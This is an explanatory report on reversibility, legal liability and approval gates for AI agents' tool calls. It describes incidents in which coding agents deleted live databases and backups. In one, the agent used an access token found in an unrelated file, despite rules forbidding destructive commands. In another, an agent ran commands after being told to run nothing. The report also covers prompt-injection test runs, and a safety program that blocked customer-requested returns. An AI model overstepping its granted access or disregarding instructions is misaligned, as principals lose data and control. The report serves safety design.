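# Which tasks AI agents can safely perform when actions are irreversible or legally binding

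## What makes an agent's action irreversible or legally binding

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools to complete a task. The person or organisation it acts for is the principal. Agents write and run computer code, pay merchants, book travel, agree to terms of service, renew prescriptions, draft court papers and sort through personal records. Mistakes in much of this work are harmless because someone notices and reverses them. Sometimes nobody can reverse a mistake, because a transfer has settled, a secret has been disclosed, or the agent has accepted terms under which the principal owes a stranger money. Whether an agent can safely do a task depends first on whether a mistake could be reversed.

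### From text to effect

An agent is built around a language model, a program that produces text. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) explains that developers surround the model with "scaffolding", software that lets it plan, store information and use outside tools. The model acts through tool calls, which are short structured messages that name a tool ("send payment", "delete file") and give details such as an amount and a recipient. The scaffolding passes each message to the outside software, often with the principal's own credentials, and that software executes the request. The result returns to the model as text, which it uses to choose the next step. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) describes this as a closed loop of planning, acting and observing, in which the user regains control only when the task finishes or fails.

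An agent's text output can cause damage within seconds. In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to founder Jer Crane, quoted in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, a single call to Railway, which hosted the data, removed the database and its volume-level backups in nine seconds.

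*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) separates informational failures from operational ones. When a chatbot misstates a fact, the error stays in its answer, which the reader can correct or ignore. An agent that acts on the same misstatement changes a record or moves money, and a later correction from the model does not undo that action.

In practice, an AI system can cause a loss without taking any action itself. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian tribunal decision, a passenger booked a last-minute flight after relying on what the airline's chatbot had told him. The tribunal found that he would not have flown had he known he would need to pay the full fare (Sookman, 2024). The chatbot's answer caused a loss because he acted on it. An agent that acts on its own answer removes the person's chance to doubt it first, unless someone deliberately builds that chance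 back in.

### What somebody can undo

An action is reversible if someone with the authority to do so can fully restore the earlier state. It is compensable if nobody can undo it but a refund, correction or similar step can largely remedy its effects. It is irreversible if nobody can undo or remedy its main effects, as when an agent discloses a secret. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate ordinary screens, gives everyday examples. Clearing a draft text field is reversible. Sending a mistaken notice is compensable, because a cancellation message can follow it. Deleting an account archive or completing a financial settlement is irreversible. The idea of compensation predates AI agents. Zhai and colleagues point to the 1987 "saga" pattern, in which a database splits a long transaction into smaller ones, each with a compensating step to run if a later one fails.

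In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) grade tool calls on a five-level scale and set three conditions for full restoration. A complete record of the earlier state must exist, the principal must already be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

PocketOS could not meet the condition about outside help, because it relied on another company's precautions to get its data back. Crane had started to rebuild the records from payment data, calendars and email when Railway, which keeps its own disaster backups in addition to its users' backups, restored the data. Railway confirmed this to Live Science, which reported it in *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The restoration did not undo the 30-hour outage recorded in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in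 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents. The residual loss from an error is the harm that remains after every possible reversal and refund, plus the cost of carrying them out.

Backups help little when the same commands can delete them. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) describes a similar case from March, in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was used during a server migration and ran commands that deleted both site founder Alexey Grigorev's live infrastructure and his backups.

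"Compensable" covers a wide range of actions, and Waghmare and Sufi warn that a compensable action can still do serious harm, or hurt people before the compensation arrives. Researchers also disagree about which actions qualify. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable because a correction can follow, while Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action. Both readings are defensible, since a second email can correct a wrong meeting time but can't retrieve a customer list sent to the wrong address. The tool's name and the agent's permission to use it are therefore poor guides to whether an action is reversible.

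A better model does not change the class of an action. It may make fewer mistakes, but it cannot recall a payment that has settled. Zhai and colleagues prove that once an agent has taken a compensable step that conflicts with what the user wants, some loss is unavoidable, and that after a conflicting irreversible step, full success is impossible. Both results follow almost directly from the definitions. In practice, the way to reduce these losses is to change the tools or the workflow, for instance by adding a cancellation function or moving the irreversible step to the end.

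### Binding in law is a separate property

A legally binding action creates, changes or ends a legal right or duty of the principal. An action can be legally binding or irreversible without being both, but people often confuse the two properties because the usual alarming examples, such as a large wire transfer, have both.

| | Does not bind the principal | Binds the principal |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone can undo it or make it good** | A saved draft | An order with a right to cancel |
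| **Nobody can** | A deleted archive with no other copy | A signed settlement |

The principal can delete a saved draft, and writing it creates no obligation to anyone. A deleted archive cannot be recovered, but the deletion gives no one a legal claim if the files were the principal's own and no law required keeping them. An order with a right to cancel is a contract, so the buyer must either pay or cancel in the agreed way before the deadline. Once the deadline passes, the buyer can no longer cancel, and the order moves to the lower row of the table even if the agent does nothing further. A signed settlement of a lawsuit ends the principal's claim. A court may set a settlement aside for fraud or a comparable defect, but not because the principal regrets it.

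The remedies also differ. Undoing a deletion depends on having access to a copy, while getting out of a contract depends on its terms, the other party and the courts. Restoring a backup does not release anyone from a contract, and the other party still knows what it has read even if the contract is cancelled.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts the actions of agents in finance into twelve classes and partly separates irreversibility from legal effect. It classes a draft filing as fully reversible, a trade within its cancellation window as partially reversible, and a wire release as irreversible. Submitting a return or a suspicious-activity report to a regulator is "irreversible, with legal effect". The same document therefore goes from fully reversible to irreversible when a person or program submits it. The "legal effect" label is too narrow, since a payment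 usually has legal effect too, because it discharges a debt.

### One booking, from search to ticket

The commit point is the step in a task after which the principal can no longer freely withdraw from the task's effects. If a traveller asks an agent to book a flight for a meeting "on Friday" and the agent chooses the wrong Friday, the traveller can freely withdraw from the booking only until the agent passes the commit point.

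It begins by comparing fares and reading the traveller's calendar. Nothing outside has changed, and correcting the date costs one new search. It fills in the booking form, and clearing the form removes the error. It places a free hold on a seat, which lapses by itself the next day. Up to here the traveller can walk away without paying anything. (Money is not the only thing at stake, though. Once the passport number has gone to the airline, nobody can unsend it, so a task can contain an irreversible disclosure well before the purchase.)

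Then the agent buys the ticket. If the fare is flexible, the purchase is binding but compensable, because the traveller can cancel it for a fee and some lost time. If the fare is non-refundable, the call that confirms the purchase is the commit point. After that, the traveller has a seat on the wrong day and cannot recover the fare unless the airline's terms or the law provide otherwise. The two purchases may use the same tool and differ in a single field of the request.

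The position of the commit point among the other steps also matters. Kolt gives the example of an agent planning an overseas holiday, which involves flights, accommodation, a visa and arrangements at home. If the agent buys a non-refundable flight first, it fixes the dates for everything else, and the traveller loses the fare if the visa comes late. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue more generally that the harm from a wrong early step includes everything that follows from it. The agent can do the same work with much less risk by checking the visa and holding a room before it buys the flight.

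Users also change their minds partway through a task. Zhai and colleagues simulated this with three tasks of 12 to 15 steps, including a travel arrangement. Their procedure returned to the point just before the earliest step that conflicted with the new instructions, reversed or compensated for everything done since, and continued from there. Over 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, it matched the quality of starting over, which wasted 14.6 times as many steps. The tools were simulated, so the runs did not test what happens when a real company refuses to reverse a step, such as an airline denying a refund.

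A user's permission is often least clear at the commit point. "Sort out my trip" plainly covers searching, but it is much less clear whether it covers a non-refundable 900-euro booking. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian call this an authority gap, which arises when the next step would create a binding commitment or a high-impact change and the user has not clearly approved that exact step. They want a policy tied to particular tools to determine which steps count as binding or high-impact, because a model that infers this from the wording of the request may be wrong.

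### The parties, and why the software cannot pay

In the booking, the traveller is the principal. The platform is the company or service that supplies the agent, its tools and its permissions. The model developer trains the underlying language model and may be a different company, as in the PocketOS case, where Cursor was the platform and Anthropic the developer. The counterparty is the other party to the transaction, here the airline. An affected third party has no role in the transaction but is harmed by it. *Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for businesses by the law firm Clifford Chance, mentions job applicants whom an agent wrongly rejects and people whose personal data it uses illegally.

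Liability is the legal duty to answer for a loss, usually by paying for it. Kolt gives it two aims: to compensate those whom agents harm, and to make the companies that build and run agents more careful. Holding the software itself liable would achieve neither, because it has no money of its own, and a fine or prison sentence would not deter a program that does not value money or freedom. Developers could in principle give an agent funds and train it to protect those funds, but Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that this would create a conflict of interest between the agent and its principal.

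The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential American summary of the law on acting for others, described computer programs in 2006 as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", though only "at present". An AI agent is therefore not an agent in the legal sense, and on this view an order sent through it is the user's own, much as if the user had sent it by fax. This position is fairly settled, but legislators could change it. The law already lets companies own property and owe debts, and legislators could do something similar for AI systems.

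English law starts from a similar premise. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-supported group under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, clarifies how English law applies to new technology. It published a statement on liability for AI harms on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The law firm Freshfields summarises the statement's premise as being that AI systems have no legal personality, so responsibility must fall on others. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains that vicarious liability, the rule that makes an employer liable for an employee's wrongs, does not extend to an AI tool because the tool is not a person. An employer may still be liable for an employee who misuses the tool. A developer or deployer may also be liable for harm that the system causes when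 acting autonomously, unless the harm was unforeseeable.

In *Moffatt*, the tribunal took Air Canada to be suggesting that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this a remarkable submission. It ordered the airline to pay $812.02, as Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me* reports.

That does not settle which person or company pays. Designers, deployers and users all contribute to what an agent does, and each can blame the others, which Kolt identifies as the "many hands" problem. Between businesses, the customer often bears the loss because, Clifford Chance warns, suppliers' standard terms tend to disclaim responsibility for the agent's actions.

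### Delegation in late 2026, and what to decide first

By late 2026 agents were in wide use, but principals were still cautious about letting them take final steps. In Anthropic's sample of 998,481 tool calls from its customers in late 2025 and early 2026, nearly half concerned software engineering, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop, and 0.8% (about 8,000 calls) appeared irreversible. A model classified the calls, and counting by call makes final steps look rare. For example, an errand with forty searches and one non-refundable purchase counts as one irreversible call in forty-one, even though the purchase was the purpose of the errand. In November, PYMNTS's *How Large US Companies Put AI Agents to Work* (2026) found that large firms had adopted agents faster than they gave them permission to do the work. Sandle (2026), in *Consumers want AI to help them shop*, reported on European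 research in which consumers were comfortable with advice from AI but most were not ready to give an agent control of their money. Webster (2026) writes in *Who Really Wants an AI Personal Assistant?* that consumers hand over control "one key at a time". Agents had already gained some control over payments, through ChatGPT Wallet, and over prescriptions, through Utah's pilots.

A principal deciding what to delegate should first find out whether anyone can undo the action, who can, and until when. If reversal is quick and cheap, even a fairly unreliable agent may be good enough. Otherwise, the principal needs to estimate how often the agent errs on this kind of task and what an error costs after refunds. That estimate shows how much a safeguard is worth, such as a spending limit, a delay, or an approval gate (a rule that stops the agent before a given action until a human accepts it). The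 results differ between payments, contracts, prescriptions, legal work and personal data because each field has its own commit points and rules about who may act. Some loss will remain despite safeguards, and who bears it affects what platforms allow their agents to do and what they charge for it.

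## How to classify an action by whether it can be undone

A tool's name is not enough to determine whether anyone can undo its effects, so the principal has to classify each call before the agent makes it. Waghmare and Sufi published a five-level scale for this in November 2026. It comes with software that assigns the classes and a register of tools they had already classified.

| Class | When it applies | What the agent may do by default |
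|---|---|---|
| **R0, no effect** | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act alone |
| **R1, restorable** | The principal can restore the earlier state exactly, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then tell the principal |
| **R2, compensable** | A known further step leads to a state the principal accepts, at a limited cost known in advance | Ask, or spend from a budget approved beforehand |
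| **R3, hard to recover** | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or open-ended effort; changes to access rights, credentials or availability also belong here | Ask every time |
| **R4, irreversible** | Nobody can recall or compensate for the effect, as with a disclosure or the loss of an only copy | Never act alone |

A person may still authorise an R4 action. The released software makes fewer distinctions than the table. It pauses for approval at R2 and above, and below R2 the agent's existing permission rules still apply.

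The class assumes that the call succeeds exactly as requested, so it does not cover faulty tools. It also does not measure how often the agent picks the wrong call or how severe the consequences are. A message telling a client that someone is running five minutes late is R4 because nobody can unsend it, even though it hardly matters. Overwriting the payroll file an hour before payday may be R1 and still matter a great deal.

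### From a tool call to a class

A principal can apply the scale in five steps.

1. List everything the call will change if it succeeds, including any messages it sends and any other programs it sets off.
2. Check each effect against the three requirements for full restoration (a complete record, the power to restore it unaided, no outsider involved). An effect that meets all three is R1.
3. If an effect fails, look for a further step that would make it good at a known cost (R2), and then for another person or company who could restore the earlier state (R3). If neither exists, or if the effect delivers content to outsiders, it is R4.
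4. Give the whole call the class of its worst effect.
5. If an answer is missing, use R4.

Suppose a tool call saves a new price list and emails it to every customer. The principal can restore the old file from a saved copy, so saving the new list is R1. Sending the emails is R4, which makes the whole call R4.

These requirements are easy to confuse. An audit log may record exactly what an entry contained before the agent changed it, but the log doesn't give anyone the power to restore the entry. A backup can be used to restore it, but if only the hosting company can do that, the agent's operator can't undo the change alone.

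The software assigns R4 to any call it does not recognise. This causes some needless interruptions, such as when somebody connects a harmless new search tool, but the alternative is to let an unknown tool run until it does damage.

A tool starts in the class of the broadest effect it can have, and narrower rules can lower the class for particular requests. Waghmare and Sufi advise that each such rule describe a form of request known to be safe. Checking only for dangerous words is too weak, because a database query that begins with SELECT, the command for reading data, can still call a function that changes data. If a detail of the request is missing or unexpected, the request stays in the higher class.

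An organisation can also lower an action's class by saving the earlier state first. It must declare what it will save, how it will restore it and how long it will keep the copy, then confirm that the copy exists before the call runs. If the copy fails, the original class applies. A copy of a private file cannot reverse a payment or an automatic process that the edit triggers, and no copy can lower the class of a disclosure. The software checks only that someone has made the declaration and confirmed the copy. It does not make the copy or check that it is complete.

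### What a tool's supplier declares

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for describing tools to the agent's software. A description can include four yes-or-no hints: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating the same call is safe, and whether it reaches outside parties (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If the supplier leaves the hints out, as many do, the default is to treat the tool as one that makes destructive changes, is unsafe to repeat, and reaches outside parties.

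None of these hints shows whether an action can be undone. A destructive call may be recoverable from a good backup, while a posted message may be impossible to take back even though posting only adds something.

The hints can also be false. A server can declare a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway, so the standard requires the agent's software to distrust hints from any server it has no reason to trust. Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created the protocol, asked during the original review how anyone could use a flag they could not rely on. The project says hints can help decide when to show a confirmation prompt, but a guarantee requires network controls or a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the software can reach. Five proposals for further hints or related features were open in March 2026, but Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which lists the changes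 for the July revision, includes none to the hints.

Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into their own classes and compared these with the classes in their register. Of the 481 tools they could compare, 118 had different classes. The hints gave a higher class for 85 of these and a lower one for 33. Every comparable R2 tool was among the mismatches, because no combination of the four hints translates into "compensable". For 61 tools, the difference would have changed whether the agent needed approval. Under the hints, the agent could have run 20 tools without the approval required under the register, and would have needed approval for 41 that it could otherwise run freely. The most worrying mismatches, if the register is right about them, are the ten tools classed as R4 in the register whose hints translate to R0.

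### How far to trust the labels

The register covers 536 tools on 20 servers, with 333 in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. More than half of the 203 tools that change anything are therefore labelled irreversible. This share counts available tools, not how often agents use them, so it does not contradict Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of agents' calls appear irreversible.

Waghmare and Sufi drafted these labels with AI assistance. As a check, Sufi reviewed 150 of them, rated 148, and agreed with the register on only 75. Sufi chose a higher class for 67 tools and a lower one for six. This was a weak check, since Sufi is a co-author and approved 139 of the ratings in batches from an AI's suggestions. The AI was wrong about at least one tool, proposing R0 for a browser search tool that can also write its results to a file.

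Sufi disagreed with the R1 labels far more often than with the R0 or R4 labels. In the sample, Sufi kept 28 of the 34 R0 labels and 30 of the 34 R4 labels, but only one of the 31 R1 labels. Sufi moved 15 of the other R1 labels to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4, partly because people differ over who could carry out the recovery and whether an outsider might have noticed the change. R1 is the class in which the agent may act first and report afterwards, so a principal should check an R1 label before relying on it.

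The software returned the expected class in all 738 checks. Waghmare and Sufi derived the expected answers from the software's own rules, so the checks confirm that it applies those rules correctly but don't test whether the rules are right.

Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to estimate how the classes would work in practice. The runs came from two public test collections, AgentDojo and τ²-bench, and the agents were built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. In 949 runs, an attacker had planted instructions in material the agent would read. The other 1,209 were ordinary. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and Waghmare and Sufi could identify the harmful action in 29 of those. They then counted the points where each approval policy would have paused the agent.

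| Policy | Harmful actions paused, of 29 | Pauses in 1,209 ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pause for high-severity calls | 9 | 1,087 |
| Pause for every call that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility classes with session tracking | 29 | 1,904 |

With session tracking, once the agent has read any data, the software raises to R4 every later call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. Model Context Protocol similarly says that whether a tool that searches email is safe depends on which other tools the agent has. All 11 additional catches depend on treating a visit to a web page as a possible way to send data out. When Waghmare and Sufi counted web visits as ordinary reading, the classes caught 18, the same number as the policy of pausing for every write.

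The classes did not reduce interruptions either. Both policies paused about 1.6 times per ordinary run, and of the 770 ordinary runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a pause under the classes. Saving copies first hardly helped, since it made only 15 file additions restorable, which removed one pause from the ordinary runs and 14 from the attacked ones. An attacker's edit to a private file is as easy to undo as anyone else's, which is a reason to assess reversibility separately from whether the principal wanted the action.

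The replay continued past every pause, so it cannot show whether a person would have refused the harmful action, or whether the agent would have finished its task after a refusal. Waghmare and Sufi do not claim that the register is entirely accurate or that using it reduces harm in practice.

Their recovery tests are more concrete, because they ran the undo commands and inspected the result. In Git, a system that records versions of files, the documented undo cleanly reversed an agent's ordinary commit (a saved version). But when the agent committed while merging two lines of work, the same undo restored the files and lost the markers showing that a merge was in progress. The register's R1 label for that tool therefore needs a condition.

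In SQLite, a small database program, deleting a newly created table restored the earlier state unless the table numbered its rows automatically. In that case, an empty internal table remained. The command that normally cancels a change did not undo an agent's update, because the tool had already made it final before returning. Only values saved before the update brought the data back.

Closing a browser tab can be reversible or irreversible, depending on the browser and the type of text field. Unsaved text in a plain text box returned when the tester reopened the tab in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor disappeared in all three. Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test specific promises of recovery, so the results can show that a promise is false but not how often undoing works. They also made every change in sequence and did not test two people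 writing at once.

### Searching for a way back before the call

A register stores a judgement that somebody made earlier. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a program that runs each time an agent proposes a change. The program searches for a sequence of actions that would undo it, and refuses the call if it finds none good enough.

For each tool that changes anything, someone who knows the field first records whether another tool exactly reverses it, it can be reversed under some condition, another tool partly compensates for it at a named loss, it uses up something irreplaceable, or it sends something outside the system. When the agent proposes a call, the program rebuilds the current state from the database and the calls made so far, then searches backwards from the proposed action for a step that would undo it.

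Each undo step receives a score between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores *w*, the describer's confidence in the entry. A conditional inverse scores *w* if its condition holds and 0 if not. A compensating step scores *w* × (1 − *loss*). Using up a resource or sending something outside scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the program refuses any sequence that scores below 0.80. If the describer assigns a cancellation a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10 for the fee, the score is 0.855 and the booking goes ahead. With a loss of 0.20, the score is 0.76 and the agent may not book.

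Kang and colleagues tested this with six models on simulated customer service tasks from τ²-bench, attempting 150 runs per model in each field. They measured mean task reward, a score for how well the agent completed its tasks.

| Field | Models that improved, of 6 | Range of change in mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4 | −0.12 to +0.18 |
| Retail | 1 | −0.24 to +0.03 |
| Telecom | 3 | −0.06 to +0.05 |

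The retail losses may have occurred because the calls the program blocked most often were returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which a customer may have asked for. It scored these calls 0 because they have effects outside the system. Low reversibility is a poor reason to refuse an action that the principal has requested, though it is a reason to check that the principal wants it. The program was also least useful with capable models. Qwen3.5-27B, which had the highest score on airline and telecom tasks without the program, did worse with it in all three fields.

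Even the airline gains are doubtful evidence that searching for a way to undo an action helps. In a separate test on one model, Kang and colleagues set the program to accept only exact inverses. The airline descriptions contain none, so the program blocked nearly every change, yet reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 with the full descriptions. The margins of error overlap. On these numbers, a weak agent gains about as much from having almost every change blocked as from a careful search. Nobody labelled the 1,745 blocked calls as harmful or harmless, so the study doesn't show how much damage the program prevented.

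The threshold also affects how often any action passes. In one logged set of airline decisions where the agent had candidate actions to consider, at least one candidate passed in 100% of decisions at a threshold of 0.50, 37% at 0.80, and 18% at 0.85.

One advantage of hand-written descriptions is that every refusal points to an entry that a person can read and correct. But somebody has to write them for each new set of tools, and Kang and colleagues did not measure how long that takes. Omissions can also be dangerous. If the writer records how to cancel an order but forgets that placing it notifies a supplier, the program may approve the call. The program also never carries out the steps that would undo a call, so the recovery plan it finds is untested.

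### The PocketOS deletion, call by call

Whether a deletion can be undone depends on the backups, as it did in the PocketOS case. Crane, the company's founder, posted his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, while the data was still missing. The agent was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a mismatch in login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company. It looked for an access token, a stored key that lets software give Railway commands, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send a single command, `volumeDelete`, with the identifier of the volume that held the live database. Live Science dates the deletion to 24 April.

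Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which differs from Crane's on permissions. Crane writes that Railway's tokens had no limits by operation or environment, so each could do everything. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed and this one had account-wide access, the broadest available, though he concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Both agree that a token made for managing domain names could delete a live database.

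The same deletion could be reversible or irreversible, depending on how someone requested it. A volume deleted through Railway's dashboard stayed recoverable for 48 hours. Abdelwahab had explained in an earlier post that the software computes a deletion time and marks the volume for removal then. A command sent directly by software, as the agent's was, took effect immediately and could not be undone. In a support thread from eleven days earlier, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee had already told a customer who lost a volume that the command deleted it immediately and permanently, and that the 48 hours applied only to the dashboard.

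Crane reports that Railway kept the backups in the same volume as the data, and that the newest copy he could recover was three months old. Abdelwahab writes that the command cascaded to the backups and made them look unavailable on the dashboard, though Railway's own disaster copies were off site. On Saturday morning, customers of the car rental firms arrived to collect vehicles, and the firms had no record of them. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Crane announced the recovery on 27 April. Abdelwahab confirms that it was complete but doesn't specify which copy Railway used.

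Applying the requirements for restoration to this one command gives a different class for the data under each arrangement.

| What happens on deletion | Class for the data |
|---|---|
| Deletion waits 48 hours and the principal can cancel it | R1 until the window closes |
| Deletion is immediate, but the principal holds a complete, current copy elsewhere | R1 |
| The call also removes the principal's backups, but the host has a copy | R3 |
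| The call removes every copy the principal knows of | R4 |

Few backups are completely current, so restoring one usually loses whatever the business has written since the last copy. For PocketOS, that would have been three months of bookings. Deleting a working database also takes a live service offline, so it is at least R3 even if every record survives. The agent's command was R3 in hindsight, but the rule for missing answers would have put it at R4 on the day, because PocketOS had no assurance that Railway could recover anything.

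A narrower rule based on the request alone could not have put the call in a lower class, because the volume's identifier was a string of characters that did not show whether the volume was for testing or live use. Crane quotes the agent's later explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Futurism cautions that Crane's account draws heavily on the agent's own diagnosis, which is not wholly reliable, but the call's class does not depend on why the agent made it.

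When classifying a deletion, a principal should check whether the same call, or a second call with the same credential, could also remove each backup. Storing backups in different regions does not by itself protect them. In 2024, with no AI agent involved, Google Cloud deleted the systems of a $124 billion Australian fund. *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (The Pragmatic Engineer, 2024) reports that copies in other regions did not stop the deletion, and that the fund kept its data because it had a backup with a different company.

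Written instructions do not change whether an action can be undone either. Crane's project rules forbade destructive commands. He also cites a December 2025 case in which a user of the same coding tool told the agent to run nothing, and it acknowledged the instruction but ran more commands. Railway's repair did change whether the action can be undone. Software commands now wait 48 hours, as dashboard commands do, and Railway also delays the deletion of backups. If the same agent sent the same command today, the customer would have two days to cancel it.

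### Common misclassifications

An undo button can erase a colleague's later work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a text file, then made a second edit to a different paragraph, as a colleague might, and restored the copy saved before the agent's change. This removed both edits in all four test files. A more careful method compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version. It removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. Where both had edited the same line, it stopped and changed nothing.

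In the Git test, after a colleague had committed later work, the command for undoing the latest commit removed the colleague's commit from the history and left the agent's in place. In the database test, deleting the agent's table also deleted a row that someone had since added. The database then matched its original state, so a check against that state would have passed. In a shared file or database, an R1 label is valid only until someone else makes a change, unless the undo procedure checks for later work first.

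Deleting a sent message removes the stored text, but people who have read it still know what it said. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put any intended delivery of content to outsiders at R4, even if the sender can delete it afterwards. But if moving a meeting automatically emails the guests, they class the action by whether someone can move the meeting back. They admit that the boundary between intended delivery and automatic notices needs clearer guidance. The content of the notice is a sensible guide to classifying the action, as it is for any other email.

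An available refund does not by itself make a payment R2, which requires a result that the principal accepts at a limited cost known beforehand. People tend to check whether a refund is available but not when it will arrive. Suppose an agent pays a supplier twice, and the supplier returns the second payment in full a week later. If the account runs out of money in the meantime and the rent payment fails, the refund does not cover the landlord's late fee or repair the tenancy. The same double payment is R2 for a principal with enough money in the account to cover the week.

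## How to decide whether an agent is reliable enough

A principal who knows an action's reversibility class can tell how lasting a mistake would be, but also needs to know how often the agent errs to decide whether the risk is worth taking. An agent that errs once in a million attempts can reasonably do things that an agent that errs once in fifty should not. A principal can settle most ordinary cases with simple arithmetic, using rough estimates of the agent's error rate and the cost of checking its work.

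### The expected-loss rule

The rule uses six quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the agent takes a wrong action
- *L*, the loss if nobody reverses it
- *u*, the share of that loss the principal can recover
- *k*, what the recovery costs
- *c*, the cost of having a person review one action
- *d*, the share of wrong actions the reviewer catches

In these terms, the residual loss, H, is:

H = (1 − u)L + k

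If an agent makes an error with probability p and each error costs the principal H on average, then unreviewed actions have an expected cost of p·H each. If review costs c per action and catches a share d of the errors, the expected cost is c + (1 − d)·p·H. Review is therefore worthwhile when c is below d·p·H, and delegation is worthwhile when its benefit exceeds the lower of the two expected costs. The benefit is mostly the time saved, minus the platform's fee. It also includes avoiding mistakes the principal would have made without the agent, such as booking the wrong date.

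The figures for the two purchases below are illustrative, not measured. The agent errs 2% of the time, and a reviewer catches 80% of its errors. A review costs $0.25 (30 seconds at $30 an hour).

| | $80 refundable purchase | $900 non-refundable flight |
|---|---|---|
| **Recoverable share, u** | 95% | 0% |
| **Cost of recovery, k** | $5 | $0 |
| **Residual loss, H** | $9 | $900 |
| **Expected cost without review** | $0.18 | $18.00 |
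| **Expected cost with review** | $0.29 | $3.85 |
| **Errors that review prevents, d·p·H** | $0.14 | $14.40 |

Reviewing the $80 purchase costs 25 cents and prevents 14 cents of loss, so it is not worth doing. Reviewing the flight also costs 25 cents but prevents $14.40 of loss. If having the flight booked is worth $10 to the traveller, delegating the booking loses $8 on average without review and gains $6.15 with it.

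Dividing c by d·H gives the error rate below which review costs more than it saves. For the $80 purchase this is about 3.5%, so an agent with a somewhat higher error rate than this one could still buy without review. For the flight it is about 0.035%, or 1 in 2,880.

Some engineers prefer a simpler rule. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has an agent escalate whenever its chance of success is below a threshold, the cost exceeds its budget, or the action is irreversible. It counts sending emails and making purchases as irreversible, so a person would have to approve the $80 order and every routine email. Because nobody needs to estimate a loss, the rule is a sensible starting point for a new agent with no record, but keeping it permanently would take up a lot of people's time on small purchases.

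### What a review costs and what it catches

A review can save more than it costs and still leave most of the risk in place. Suppose the traveller approves bookings almost without reading them and catches only 10% of the errors. Reviewing the flight still prevents $1.80 of expected loss for 25 cents, but the total expected cost only falls from $18 to $16.45. To know whether an approval gate works, a principal needs to measure d, the share of errors the reviewer catches, for instance by adding known errors to the queue.

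Reviewers also make mistakes, which the simple rule leaves out. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) includes them in a similar calculation for robots that diagnose and repair faults. The human answers correctly 80% of the time, gives no useful answer 15% of the time, and gives a wrong one 5% of the time. A repair costs 1 unit, a wrong repair costs 10 more, and a question costs 3. A robot that diagnoses 40% of faults correctly should ask, because the expected cost is 5.4 for asking and 7.0 for acting. If the robot diagnoses 80% correctly, the expected costs are 4.8 for asking and 3.0 for acting, so it should act.

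The break-even accuracy in that example is 59%. It rises to 82% if the penalty for asking a question is 1 unit, and if the penalty is 10, the robot should never ask. The relevant accuracy is that of the robot that has to act, so a better diagnostic program doesn't help unless that robot uses it.

An agent can also refuse to act. *CATWAY* (2026), a decision method for robots that use language models, sets two cut-offs based on the costs of the different errors. The robot acts if the probability that a command is clear is above the upper cut-off, refuses if it is below the lower one, and asks if it is in between.

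The cost of a review, c, also depends on how many other questions are waiting for the same person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) works through a case in which an agent can either search for an answer or ask a human who is free half the time. If the agent has nothing else to do, it should search first, and the human answers 50% of the time. If it can do other work while it waits, it should ask at once, and the human answers 75% of the time. Asking at once helps the agent's task, but if a company ran hundreds of agents this way, its reviewers would be busier and c would rise.

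One way to reduce the amount of review is to check only the cases where help would change the result. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026) treats this as an optimisation problem, in which the agent asks for help as rarely as possible while limiting the rate of "missed support", meaning cases where it acted alone and help would have improved the output. For the flight, that could mean reviewing only requests with an unclear date. How much review this saves depends on how well the agent recognises those requests.

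### Testing a claimed error rate

The rule depends on a good estimate of p, and a short run of successes is weak evidence that p is low. If an agent's true error rate is p and its trials are independent, the chance of n trials in a row without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n.

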